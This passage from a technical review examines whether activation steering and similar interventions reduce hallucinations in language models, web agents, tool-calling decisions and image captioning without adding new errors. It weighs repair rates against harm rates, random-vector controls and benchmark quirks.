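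Training v⁻ addresses the failure that Goyal and Daumé found. The training prompts contain the note but ask about a different subject, and training adjusts v⁻ until the output resembles what the model produces without the note. Goyal and Daumé's added examples contained no passage, so they could not teach the model to disregard one.

The results below are for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact, a dataset of invented changes to facts. The last column shows the share of neighbour questions the model still gets right, out of those it answers correctly with no note.

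| | Note adopted (reworded questions) | Note misused (all neighbours) | Right neighbour answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note alone | 88.2% | 39.2% | 67.8% |
| Note and one vector for all questions | 88.2% | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Note and random vector | 88.3% | 38.8% | 69.1% |
| Note and gated vectors | 96.7% | 7.5% | 81.7% |
| Gated vectors without the note | 1.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |

The second row shows the same finding as Goyal and Daumé's, with a different dataset and a measure that identifies the cause. A vector that steered the model towards the note on every question made it misapply the note more often, but a random vector of the same size did not. The gated pair improved both behaviours.

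The gate seems to account for most of the drop in misuse. When Zhao and Wu kept each note's gate but used another note's vectors, misuse still fell to 12.8%. Using vectors averaged over all 300 notes worked almost as well overall as using each note's own.

The method also reduced misuse on other models. Among neighbours that the model could answer correctly without the note, misuse fell from 20.2% to 1.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 9.3% to 1.9% on Phi-4 and from 14.3% to 7.4% on Gemma-3-27B. It fell only from 5.3% to 4.9% on Qwen3-14B, though there was less misuse to correct.

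### Fewer misused notes, more errors of other kinds

The fall in misuse from 39.2% to 7.5% makes the method look safer than it is, because an answer can be wrong without repeating the note. The percentages for Qwen3-8B fit a set of 230 neighbour questions that the model first got right, so the approximate counts are easy to recover, assuming that every misuse also made the answer wrong:

| Of 230 right neighbour answers | Note alone | Note and gated vectors |
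|---|---|---|
| Replaced by the note's answer | 56 | 11 |
| Spoiled in some other way | 18 | 31 |
| Still right | 156 | 188 |

Steering removed most of the misuse but appears to have added other errors. The vectors themselves probably caused these, since they made about 37 of the 230 answers wrong even with no note in the prompt. Overall, steering saved 32 answers, a worthwhile gain, but the harm rate was still 18% compared with the model on its own.

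On a second dataset, zsRE, the neighbour questions are unrelated to the note. The note alone still turned about 30% of the right answers wrong, although fewer than 2% of the answers repeated it. A control that counted only copied answers would have missed nearly all of that harm. The gated vectors reduced the loss only to about 26%. The set has only about 54 such questions.

Leaving an irrelevant note out of the prompt works better than steering against it. In another test, Zhao and Wu gave an agent 300 notes and a standard keyword search that picked two for each question. The model kept 64.9% of its correct answers to neighbour questions. Adding the gated vectors raised this to 78.5%. Using the same gate to withhold notes that didn't match, without steering, raised it to 96.9%. Withholding notes lowered adoption by only about one point, and adding steering then raised adoption by seven points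 with no further net loss of correct neighbour answers.

All of this depends on the gate identifying the relevant notes, which is harder when a question requires several facts. For example, a question might ask for the nationality of a book's author, with one note naming the author and another giving that person's nationality. The second note is essential, but its subject does not appear in the question, so the gate classifies it as irrelevant and v⁻ suppresses it. On questions of this kind, the gated pair lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 62.2%. Zhao and Wu therefore use only v⁺ for them, which gave 69.3%, but this requires knowing the type of question in advance.

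## A web agent that invents page elements

A web agent also has to keep to supplied text, in this case a list of the actions available on the current page. Trying to type in a search box that the page doesn't have is a faithfulness hallucination. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) steered an agent away from such errors and counted how many errors this fixed and how many valid actions it harmed. Their results are detailed enough to show when steering would do more good than harm.

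### The list of permitted actions

The tasks come from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 realistic tasks on 136 live websites, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*. Aghzal and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these tasks, allowing at most ten actions per task. At every step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page and a JSON list of available actions.

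Each listed action has a type, such as clicking or typing, and a selector, a string that identifies an element in the page's code. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then copy an action from the list. It could change only an explanatory note and the value to enter or select.

A hallucinated action is one that does not appear on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's site, the model tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword". The list had no such box, but the model could have clicked a "Shop" link.

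This definition also covers copying mistakes. An earlier draft of the study, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, shows an action that differs from a listed one only by a missing bracket. Some repairs may therefore correct a typo rather than an invented element.

The 300 runs produced 2,071 actions, of which 32.6% (about 675) were hallucinated. The other 1,396 or so were valid and could serve as control inputs. In about half of the valid steps, the agent reused a selector value from an earlier step, which it could recover from its history even when the researchers corrupted the list. It may be harder to make the agent get these actions wrong than new choices.

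### From a probe to a steering vector

Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes to tell hallucinated actions from valid ones, using activations from each of the model's 28 layers at three points: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector, and the start of the value inside the selector that picks out a particular element. They split the data by episode, with 1,433 actions for training, 282 for development and 356 for testing.

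The best probe had an AUROC of 0.80 at the end of the prompt, so the error was fairly predictable before the model had written anything. The signal was stronger at the two later points.

To get a steering vector from a probe, one has to undo the scaling used in training. The probe divides each activation coordinate by its standard deviation σ before applying its weights w, so a change in the original activation affects the probe's score through w/σ. The steering vector is

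v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

The minus sign points it towards the valid side. Since v has length 1, the strength α is the distance that steering moves the activation. The researchers tried six combinations of position and layer, each at five strengths. Steering at the start of the selector in layer 17 gave these results:

| Strength | Hallucinated actions repaired | Valid actions harmed | Break-even hallucination rate |
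|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | 38.2% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 96.9% | 100% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of unsteered actions that must be hallucinated for steering to repair as many actions as it harms.

The success of steering depended heavily on where it was applied. It never repaired more than 41.5% of hallucinations at the end of the prompt or 46.3% at the start of the value, although probes at the start of the value detected hallucinations well. By that point, the model has already written part of the selector. If that part specifies a text box and the page lists none, there may be no valid way to finish the selector.

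The 85% repair rate is far higher than the zero Roy and colleagues got by steering along a probe's direction on trivia questions. One likely reason is that the agent doesn't need any missing fact, because its prompt lists every valid action. It also has several acceptable outputs to choose from. When Aghzal and colleagues deleted the model's chosen action from the list at the first step, the model hallucinated in only 38% of cases and otherwise picked another listed action.

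### Errors removed and errors added

The headline rates are a repair rate of 85% and a harm rate of 7%. Suppose that 32.6% of the actions in the test set are hallucinated, as in the full dataset. Out of 1,000 actions, 326 are then hallucinated and 674 valid. Steering repairs 277 of the 326, leaving 49, and spoils 47 of the 674. The new hallucination rate is

0.326 × 0.15 + 0.674 × 0.07 = 0.049 + 0.047 = 0.096

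Steering reduces hallucinations from 32.6% to about 9.6%, but about half of the remaining errors are new ones that steering caused.

The balance changes if the agent hallucinates less to begin with. If e is the initial hallucination rate, steering removes 0.85e and adds 0.07(1 − e). These are equal when

e = 0.07 / (0.85 + 0.07) = 7.6%

Below that rate, the same steering would add more errors than it removes. The break-even accuracy is therefore 92.4%.

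Changing the prompt can bring an agent's rate of invalid actions below 7.6%. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026), 34.0% of GPT-5-nano's actions were invalid when it had to write each one out in full, compared with 2.0% when it only had to give the ID number of a listed action. Steering with the rates above would raise that 2.0% to about 7.2%. The steering rates would probably differ for another model and output format, but someone who improved the prompt and kept the old steering vector could easily get more invalid actions than without steering.

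A setting with a lower repair rate can also leave fewer errors in total. At a strength of 20, steering would leave about 10% of actions hallucinated, nearly the same as at 40, but would newly spoil only about two in every hundred actions, compared with nearly five at 40. A strength of 40 leaves fewer total errors only if more than about 28% of actions are hallucinated at the start.

The published percentages fit a test on 170 actions, of which 41 (24%) were hallucinated and 129 were valid before steering. On those actions, a strength of 40 would have left 15 errors (6 old and 9 new), and a strength of 20 would have left 14 (10 old and 4 new).

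With only nine valid actions spoiled, the true harm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 13%, and the break-even rate would vary over much the same range. Aghzal and colleagues also report the rates for "confirmed" cases, which seem to make up about half of the test actions. If confirming a case meant dropping actions that varied from run to run, the controls would exclude some of the actions that are easiest to spoil.

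A program could avoid the new errors by checking whether the unsteered action is on the list and steering the model on a second attempt only if it isn't. At the same repair rate, this would leave 4.9% of actions hallucinated instead of 9.6%, and no valid action would change. Retrying without steering may also work. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes an agent that receives an error message when an action fails a check and gets up to five more attempts.

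### Editing selected components

Aghzal and colleagues also tried changing particular parts of the model, following a method from *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024). Some attention heads copy information from the prompt, while the MLP blocks are thought to supply much of what the model learned in training. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat tended to contradict or go beyond a supplied document when its later MLP blocks contributed too much and it lost what the copying heads had retrieved. They therefore amplify those heads and damp those blocks.

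The researchers tripled the output of chosen attention heads in the web agent and, in most settings, halved the output of chosen MLP blocks. The last column below applies the results to 1,000 actions, of which the usual 32.6% are hallucinated.

| Intervention | Repaired | Harmed | Change in hallucinated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 heads, MLP blocks 22–24 | 8.9% | 2.4% | −13 |
| Ten selected heads, MLP blocks 13, 15 and 24 | 4.4% | 3.5% | +10 |
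| All heads in layers 22 and 27 | 5.9% | 27.6% | +167 |
| Steering vector, strength 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | −231 |

Even the best edit removed few errors, and amplifying the heads in layer 27 as well did far more harm than good. The edits did worse than the steering vector partly because the researchers made them at the start of the selector's value, where even steering repaired at most 46.3% of errors.

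The setting in the second row harms more actions than it repairs. It repairs 4.4% of hallucinated actions and harms 3.5% of valid ones, but there are about twice as many valid actions. The paper describes this result as a modest gain because the repair rate is higher than the harm rate. The appendix ranks 44 settings by repair rate minus harm rate. Of the 17 with a positive score, six would increase the number of hallucinated actions at the original hallucination rate of 32.6%.

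The harm also differed from the model's natural errors. Multiplying one MLP block's output by ten turned a valid selector value into "VAR-1" followed by a long string of zeros. The model's own hallucinations usually name something a website might have, such as a search box. Breaking a valid action this way is therefore weak evidence about why the model hallucinates.

### The same list in another format

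Aghzal and colleagues tested whether the steering vector depended on the prompt's format by replacing the JSON list with a numbered markdown list. They ran the same 300 tasks with the same selectors and had the model answer in the new format, but still used the vector built from JSON prompts.

| Strength | Repaired, JSON | Repaired, markdown | Harmed, JSON | Harmed, markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
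| 10 | 43.9% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 41.9% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 58.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

At a strength of 40, the repair rate fell by 27 points while the harm rate stayed the same. The vector had lost about a third of its benefit, but someone monitoring only the control inputs would not have noticed. The break-even hallucination rate rose from 7.6% to 10.8%.

The paper doesn't report a hallucination rate for the markdown prompts, so the net gain is unknown. If the rate were still 32.6%, steering would reduce it to about 18%, almost twice the steered rate with JSON.

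Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the probe had learned a direction tied partly to the format. That seems likely, since the probes also became much less accurate on the markdown prompts. A different mix of errors could also explain some of the drop. The markdown percentages are consistent with 31 hallucinated actions instead of 41, and the errors the model made in the new format may have been harder to correct.

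Rebuilding the vector from markdown prompts might restore the benefit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors built from the same data with different prompt templates. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs had almost unrelated directions, yet the templates gave similar results on average. Aghzal and colleagues did not test a rebuilt vector or a random one of the same size. Testing a random vector could have shown whether the constant 7% harm comes from general disturbance, which would probably depend less on the format.

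### A valid action can be the wrong one

All these rates count an action as valid if it is on the list, even if it doesn't help with the task. On the CarMax page, a click on any listed link would count as a repair, including one that led to job vacancies. If steering replaced a useful click with a useless one that was also on the list, the harm rate would not include it. So the rate of useful repairs is probably lower than 85%, and the rate of harm is probably higher than 7%.

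In an example from Liu and colleagues, an agent has to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and it invents a "Submit" button. They class this as a hallucination because the agent is wrong about what the page contains. It would be a planning error if the agent saw the page correctly but chose a bad action. If steering made the agent click "Cancel", the action would be valid and would count as repaired, but the user would be worse off than if the agent had tried to click the nonexistent button and nothing had happened.

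In the experiments with GPT-5-nano, 34.2% of actions were valid but left the page unchanged. The model completed only 36.4% of tasks even with a human-written plan. Restricting it to ID numbers nearly eliminated invalid actions, but it then tended to choose arbitrarily when uncertain.

Small harm rates also add up over a task. The runs in the steering study averaged about seven actions. If each of seven valid actions independently had a 7% chance of being spoiled, about 40% of runs would contain at least one spoiled action. The agent might recover from some of these, but a different action can take it to a different page. When the researchers deleted the chosen action at the first step, the original and altered runs agreed on the next action only 28% of the time. To measure the effect on users, researchers would need to run whole tasks with and without steering and compare how many the agent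 completes.

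## Choosing whether to call a tool

An agent that can call tools, such as a flight search or a company database, must first decide whether to call one, whereas the web agent had to take an action from its list at every step. If the agent calls a flight search when the user hasn't named a departure city, it has to invent the city. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) steers this decision in seven models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters. Its auditing procedure, SAKIKO, records what each changed decision changed to, so it also detects cases where steering replaces one error with another.

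### Four possible actions

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) present a benchmark of 3,652 test questions, most of which come with descriptions of one or more tools. The model can respond in four ways:

- call a tool;
- ask the user for missing information;
- answer directly;
- decline, by saying that it cannot answer with the tools it has.

Every question needs live data, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is always a hallucination. A tool call is also a hallucination if no supplied tool fits the request or the user left out a required detail. Other errors are merely overcautious, such as asking for a detail the user already gave.

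Ross and colleagues began with existing questions that a tool call could answer. They had a language model rewrite these questions, either to remove a required detail or to ask for something related that the tool could not provide. The benchmark therefore contains many similar requests that need different actions.

For each question, Li and Li took four ready-made responses, one for each action, and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its decision. The models didn't write their own replies. Li and Li used 2,556 questions to build the steering vectors, 548 to choose settings and 548 for the final test.

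### Sorting errors by direction

Li and Li sort errors by the correct action and the one the model chose. For example, calling a tool instead of declining is one type, and calling a tool instead of asking for information is another. They count the errors of each type on the training questions and build a separate steering vector for each type that has enough examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, three types made up about 78% of all errors.

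Using a separate vector for each type of error seems worthwhile. The three vectors for Qwen2.5-7B had cosine similarities of only 0.49 to 0.71. On Phi-3.5-mini, applying one type's vector to another type of error spoiled 17 more decisions than it corrected.

The gate consists of a probe for each type of error, which reads the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The probe learns to tell errors of that type from right decisions of every kind. If its score for a new question passes a threshold, the model processes the question again with the vector added at an earlier layer:

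h′ = h + q·s·d

Here d is a direction of length 1, s is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and q is the strength. If no probe passes its threshold, the original decision stands.

In their later experiments, Li and Li used the lowest threshold at which at least half of the gate's selections were errors of the intended type. This standard is lenient because up to half of the selections can be other cases, including correct decisions.

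### Five outcomes on Phi-3.5-mini

With four possible actions, steering can move a wrong decision to another wrong action instead of the right one. This problem does not arise in *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which used a gate to steer between only two actions, calling a tool and not calling one, so leaving the wrong action meant reaching the right one.

On Phi-3.5-mini, the gate selected 293 of the 548 test questions. The model had got 200 of these wrong and 93 right.

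| Decision before steering | Decision after steering | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right action | 107 |
| Wrong | Different wrong action | 46 |
| Wrong | Same wrong action | 47 |
| Right | Same right action | 41 |
| Right | Wrong action | 52 |

Steering corrected 107 wrong decisions and made 52 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy from 48% to 58%. A benchmark table that listed only accuracy would show the improvement but not the 52 new errors.

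The net gain leaves out the 46 decisions that steering changed from one error to another. They made up 30% of the errors that steering changed. Some of these changes may have helped the user, because an unnecessary question usually does less damage than a tool call with invented details. Others may have made things worse. Li and Li count all wrong actions equally, so their totals don't separate the helpful changes from the harmful ones.

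In one of their examples, about an agent with a flight-search tool, the same change in behaviour can have three different results. In each case, the model calls the tool without steering but asks the user for information instead when steered.

| User's request | Right action | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flight, with no departure city given | Ask for the city | Repair: the model no longer invents a city |
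| Check a flight's status, which the tool cannot do | Decline | New error: the model asks for a flight number it cannot use |
| Find a flight, with all details given | Call the tool | Harm: the model asks an unnecessary question |

These count as +1, 0 and −1 towards accuracy. The example is only an illustration, and the totals of 107, 46 and 52 include other changes too. The vector pushes the model from calling towards asking on all three requests, so accuracy depends heavily on whether the gate selects only the requests that need that push. Those requests may differ from the others by a single detail.

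### Two denominators for harm

Phi-3.5-mini made 264 right decisions before steering, but the gate touched only 93 of them. Li and Li therefore report the 52 spoiled decisions in two ways:

- 52 / 264 = 19.7% of all right decisions;
- 52 / 93 = 55.9% of the right decisions that the gate touched.

The 19.7% figure is the harm rate as defined earlier. It estimates how much of the model's correct work steering would spoil on a similar mix of requests, and it is the one to use when calculating the change in accuracy. The 55.9% figure estimates how likely steering is to spoil a right decision that the gate selects by mistake.

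Multiplying the second figure by the share of right decisions that the gate touched gives the first:

19.7% = (93 / 264) × 55.9%

The harm rate can change with the requests even if the vector stays the same. If the gate triggered steering on 70% of right decisions instead of 35%, and steering spoiled the additional ones at the same rate, the harm rate would double to about 39%. A low overall harm rate can therefore depend on a gate that happens to work well on the test questions.

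A stricter gate would lower the overall rate of spoiled decisions by selecting fewer right ones, but it would not make steering safer for those it still selected. Probe confidence was about the same for decisions that steering spoiled as for those that stayed right. Even at a threshold of 0.9, steering spoiled more than half of the right decisions that the gate selected.

The exact amount of harm is uncertain. Li and Li ran the whole procedure with five random seeds, re-selecting the threshold and strength in three of the runs. The net gain was between 53 and 67 each time, but the number of spoiled decisions ranged from 16 to 52, a harm rate of 6% to 20%. The run described above had the most harm. In another attempt with the same code, settings and seed, the gate selected 243 questions instead of 293, and steering spoiled 44 right decisions. Li and Li could not establish why the two attempts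 differed.

### Comparisons with random vectors

Li and Li also replaced their steering vectors with random ones of the same size and used the same gate. For three of the older models, they report these net gains:

| Model | Steering vector | Random vectors | Reversed steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +79 | +25 on average, +50 at best | +16 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +55 | +14 | +14 |
| Mistral-7B | +12 | +29 on average | +19 |

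On Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, the steering vector did much better than the random vectors, so its direction evidently mattered. On Mistral-7B, its gain of 12 would look like a modest success in an accuracy table, but 17 of 20 random vectors matched or beat it. Llama-3.1-8B also failed this test, with as many as 5 of 20 random vectors matching the steering vector.

The gate probably explains much of why random vectors helped, because it selects questions that the model tends to get wrong. On Phi-3.5-mini, the selection contained about twice as many wrong decisions as right ones, so a random change had more chances to correct an error than to spoil a right decision. A positive net gain is therefore weak evidence that a steering vector represents the intended correction. Basu and colleagues met a similar problem with medical hazards on Steerling-8B, where targeted changes were statistically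 indistinguishable from random ones (p = 0.84).

The Mistral-7B result comes from secondary records rather than the original per-decision data, and according to those records, the way the vector was built is suspect. The result shows that this vector did no better than chance, but a vector built with another method might work.

For three newer models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B, Li and Li used a stricter test with 59 random vectors. They steered only one type of error, calling a tool when the model should decline, and measured

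target gain = (errors moved to the right action − errors moved to another wrong action) / all errors of that type

No random vector matched the steering vector on any of the three models. On Qwen3-8B, the target gain was 0.276 with the steering vector and at most 0.023 with a random vector. The p-value was 1/60, or 0.017, the lowest possible with 59 random vectors.

### No harms, but only six chances

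On Qwen3-8B, all 211 decisions that were originally right stayed right under steering. Steering corrected 38 of the 87 errors of the chosen type and changed 14 to a different wrong action. It looks far safer here than on Phi-3.5-mini.

However, the gate applied steering to only 6 of the 211 right decisions. The overall harm rate on questions like these is probably very low, with a 95% upper bound of 1.4%. But six decisions are too few to show much about how steering affects a right decision when the gate applies it by mistake. Even with no harms among the six, the true rate for such decisions could be as high as 39%.

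In Li and Li's test without the gate, the vector spoiled 29 of 176 correct decisions (16.5%), and the net gain on the targeted type of error fell from 38 to 13. This suggests that the vector can do harm, so the good result on Qwen3-8B depends on the gate keeping it away from correct decisions.

Removing the gate doesn't always lower the net gain. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the net gain from 79 to 94. The published ratios imply that corrected decisions rose from 92 to 116 and spoiled ones from 13 to 22.

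Li and Li also tried adding a fixed adjustment to the scores of the four responses on Qwen3-8B, without changing any activations. Across all error types, this produced a net gain of 39, compared with 40 for steering. It moved 21 errors of the chosen type to a different wrong action, while steering moved 14, but that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer steering over the simpler method.

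### Conditions for claiming a repair

Before opening the test set for the three newer models, Li and Li fixed ten conditions that a result had to meet before they would call it a repair. This prevented them from choosing whichever measure made the results look best. The conditions cover four matters:

- The test contains at least 30 errors of the chosen type, steering at zero strength reproduces the original decisions exactly, and the run has no technical faults.
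- The steering vector beats the random vectors, with a p-value of at most 0.05.
- The target gain is above zero, and more than half of the errors that leave their original action reach the right one. The lower ends of the 95% intervals for both figures must also pass.
- Steering spoils at most 5% of all right decisions, and the upper end of the interval must also be within that limit.

A result had to meet all ten. Only Qwen3-8B did.

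| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors moved to the right action | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Errors moved to another wrong action | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Share of moved errors that reached the right action | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| Lower end of the 95% interval for that share | 60% | 46% | 44% |
| Right decisions spoiled, of those touched | 0 of 6 | 1 of 50 | 1 of 11 |
| Verdict | Accepted | Declined | Declined |

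Qwen3-4B had a net gain of 39 over all its errors, one less than Qwen3-8B. But 27 of the 64 errors that moved went to another wrong action, so the true share reaching the right action could plausibly be below half. That share could also plausibly be below half for Gemma-2-9B, where only 27 errors moved. For both models, the interval for target gain also included zero.

Steering may still have worked on the two declined models. Li and Li estimate that a test would need about 245 moved errors to have a good chance of showing that a true share of 58% is above half. For a true share of 73%, about 30 would be enough, and Qwen3-8B had 52.

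The conditions for harm are less demanding than they look because they measure harms as a share of all right decisions. A gate that touches very few of these decisions can pass even if steering often spoils the ones it touches. To show that steering spoils less than 5% of touched decisions, a test with no harms would need at least 59 of them. None of the three models had that many, so all would have failed a condition based on touched decisions.

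Li and Li's method for calculating the interval also has a weakness. They repeatedly resampled the observed decisions. If none of those decisions is a harm, no resample can contain one, so the upper end of the interval is always zero. Qwen3-8B therefore could not have failed this condition, though it would also have passed with the more informative bound of 1.4%.

Li and Li gave no formal verdict on the four older models because they had tested those models before writing the conditions. When steering changed a wrong action on Phi-3.5-mini, the new action was right 70% of the time, but the harm rate was 19.7%, well above the 5% limit.

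### From choosing an action to carrying it out

All the tested models were small, and where their accuracy can be worked out, they chose the right action less than half the time. A more accurate model has more right answers that steering could make wrong. Steering repaired 38% of all Phi-3.5-mini's errors. At that repair rate and a harm rate of 20%, steering breaks even when a model's accuracy is about 66%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64% on a sample of When2Call in 2025, so steering with the same rates would raise its accuracy by less than one point.

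The answer key is imperfect too. Ross and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers were sound. At those rates, the 548 test items would include about 44 flawed questions and 33 flawed answers. These flaws affect the scores with and without steering, so they don't cancel the gains, but some repairs and harms are probably misclassified.

A right decision in SAKIKO is also only a choice of action, so the score doesn't show whether a model that correctly prefers to call a tool would call the right function with the right details. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked this in *To Call or Not to Call*, where they steered six models against unnecessary tool calls on the same benchmark, without a gate. On five of the models, steering preserved 95.7% of the needed calls the models had made, and the accuracy of the functions and details in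 those calls hardly changed. Nearly all the lost calls had weaker support in the models' activations, which fits the earlier account of narrow margins. On the sixth model, Gemma-3-1B, steering removed 24.2% of the calls.

The effect of losing a tool call depends on whether the model needed the tool. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered models away from tools and measured the accuracy of their final answers. On mathematics questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average number of tool calls per question fell from 1.93 to 0.35, while its accuracy fell only from 51% to 48%. On questions that required up-to-date information, tool calls fell much less, from 2.05 to 1.50, but accuracy fell more, from 56% to 45%. On these questions, steering must therefore have turned at least 19% of the originally right answers wrong.

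## Images and speech: fewer inventions, fewer true statements

Steering a model away from tool calls can also prevent some calls it needed, and something similar happens with images and speech. Hallucination here means output that the image or recording doesn't support. A model that says less about a picture, or answers "no" more often, invents fewer objects but also leaves out more of the real ones. This can improve its scores on both of the standard image tests, CHAIR and POPE.

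### Shorter captions and CHAIR

CHAIR compares the objects a caption names with a list of the objects in the image. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its two scores. CHAIR-I is the share of object mentions that are invented, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one invented object. Lower scores are better on both.

Suppose a photograph shows a man, a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a car, and steering shortens the model's caption:

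| | Caption | CHAIR-I | Real objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A man throws a frisbee to a dog by a bench, with a car, a bicycle and a bird behind them. | 2/7 = 29% | 5 of 5 |
| After | A man plays with a dog. | 0% | 2 of 5 |

The second caption gets a perfect score, although it has lost three true objects along with the two false ones. If a caption names t real objects and f invented ones, and the image contains n objects, then

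CHAIR-I = f / (t + f) and recall = t / n

CHAIR-I doesn't depend on n, so a caption loses nothing by leaving objects out.

CHAIR-S can fall when captions name fewer objects, even if the model is just as likely to be wrong about each one. If every mention has an independent 10% chance of being invented, a caption with seven mentions has a 52% chance of containing an invention (1 − 0.9⁷), and a caption with two has a 19% chance. Going from seven mentions to two would lower CHAIR-S by 33 points while CHAIR-I stayed at 10%.

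The matching controls are recall of the objects present and caption length. One can also compare captions in pairs and count the real objects named only in the first caption. In the example, this gives a harm rate of 3/5, or 60%.

Caption length is worth recording even when recall is available, because recall usually covers only the objects on CHAIR's list. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that this list has only 80 categories and a fixed set of synonyms. A steered model could stop mentioning everything else in the picture without changing its CHAIR score or its recall.

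Matching caption length may not be enough. Chen and colleagues had a model continue either a plain opening or one with extra descriptive words, and kept the continuations equally long. The descriptive opening raised CHAIR-S from 20.0% to 31.7%, but CHAIR-I only from 23.7% to 24.1%. The model may have named more objects at about the same error rate, so it is safer to count objects as well as words.

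### POPE and a shift towards "no"

POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". The object is absent in half of them, and answering "yes" to one of these is a hallucination. Researchers choose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often occur alongside those in the image ("adversarial").

Let R be the recall, meaning the share of present objects to which the model answers "yes", and H the share of absent objects to which it answers "yes". Because the two kinds of question are equally common,

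accuracy = (R + 1 − H) / 2

Rearranging gives R = 2 × accuracy − 1 + H. So if a method lowers H by ten points and accuracy stays the same, recall also falls by ten points. A method that greatly reduces hallucination on POPE without changing accuracy therefore misses one more real object for every false object it removes.

A general shift towards "no" can also raise accuracy, if the model says "yes" too readily to begin with. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

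| | "Yes" to 50 present objects | "Yes" to 50 absent objects | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 48 | 14 | 84% |
| Small shift towards "no" | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Larger shift towards "no" | 38 | 2 | 86% |

The shift raises the amount of evidence the model needs before it answers "yes", without improving its ability to identify what is in an image. Even the larger shift leaves accuracy above its starting point, although the model misses ten objects it used to recognise.

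The obvious control is recall, the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes". It is more sensitive than the overall harm rate because a shift towards "no" cannot make a correct "no" wrong. The ten correct answers that were lost are 12% of the 84 that were right at first, but 21% of the 48 correct "yes" answers.

Whether shifting answers towards "yes" or "no" raises the score depends on the model and the images. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reports a bias towards "yes" in a wide variety of yes-or-no tasks. But Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that models leaned towards "no" on most parts of POPE.

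### Contrastive decoding and the answer "yes"

Yin and colleagues studied contrastive decoding for images, which changes token scores, as DoLa does. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model once with the image and once with a noisy copy of it. It then pushes the scores away from those for the noisy copy, on the theory that the noise brings out hallucinations. If m is the lead of "yes" over "no" with the real image, and m_noisy the lead with the noisy one, then

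new lead = m + α(m − m_noisy)

Noise mainly made the model answer "no" more often. On POPE's random questions about COCO, a standard collection of photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% with the real images and 28.2% with the noisy ones. Pushing away from the noisy scores therefore pushed the model towards "yes".

The accuracies and shares of "yes" answers that Yin and colleagues report are enough to calculate recall and the hallucination rate, which are in the last two columns:

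| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Present objects recognised | Absent objects invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random, no VCD | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO random, VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA adversarial, no VCD | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

On the COCO questions, VCD raised accuracy but nearly quadrupled the rate of hallucination it was supposed to reduce. The model had leaned towards "no", and VCD pushed it towards "yes". More of the added "yes" answers were about real objects than invented ones, so accuracy rose. On GQA, another set of images, the model already leaned towards "yes", and the same push lowered accuracy.

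Yin and colleagues then showed that much cruder methods work equally well. One adds the instruction "Answer Yes if possible", and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. The second scored 89.6% on the COCO questions, a point more than VCD.

The other source of VCD's gains is a rule, also used in DoLa, that removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. If a model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, random sampling will produce "yes" about once in eleven tries, but the rule removes it altogether. Methods that include this rule therefore look better than plain sampling for a reason unrelated to the image. In Yin and colleagues' GQA results, the rule alone gives between 52% and 93% of VCD's gain, so they somewhat overstate its effect when they credit it with nearly all of the improvement under sampling.

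Bendre and colleagues reached similar conclusions by looking at individual answers. VCD moved 96.5% of LLaVA's hallucinated "yes" answers further towards "yes". They also tried adding the same constant to the lead of "yes" over "no" on every question. The constant contains no information about any image, yet it raised accuracy from the unmodified model's 85.5% to 86.9% and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose it by trying many values on the same 9,000 questions, which inflates its accuracy a little.

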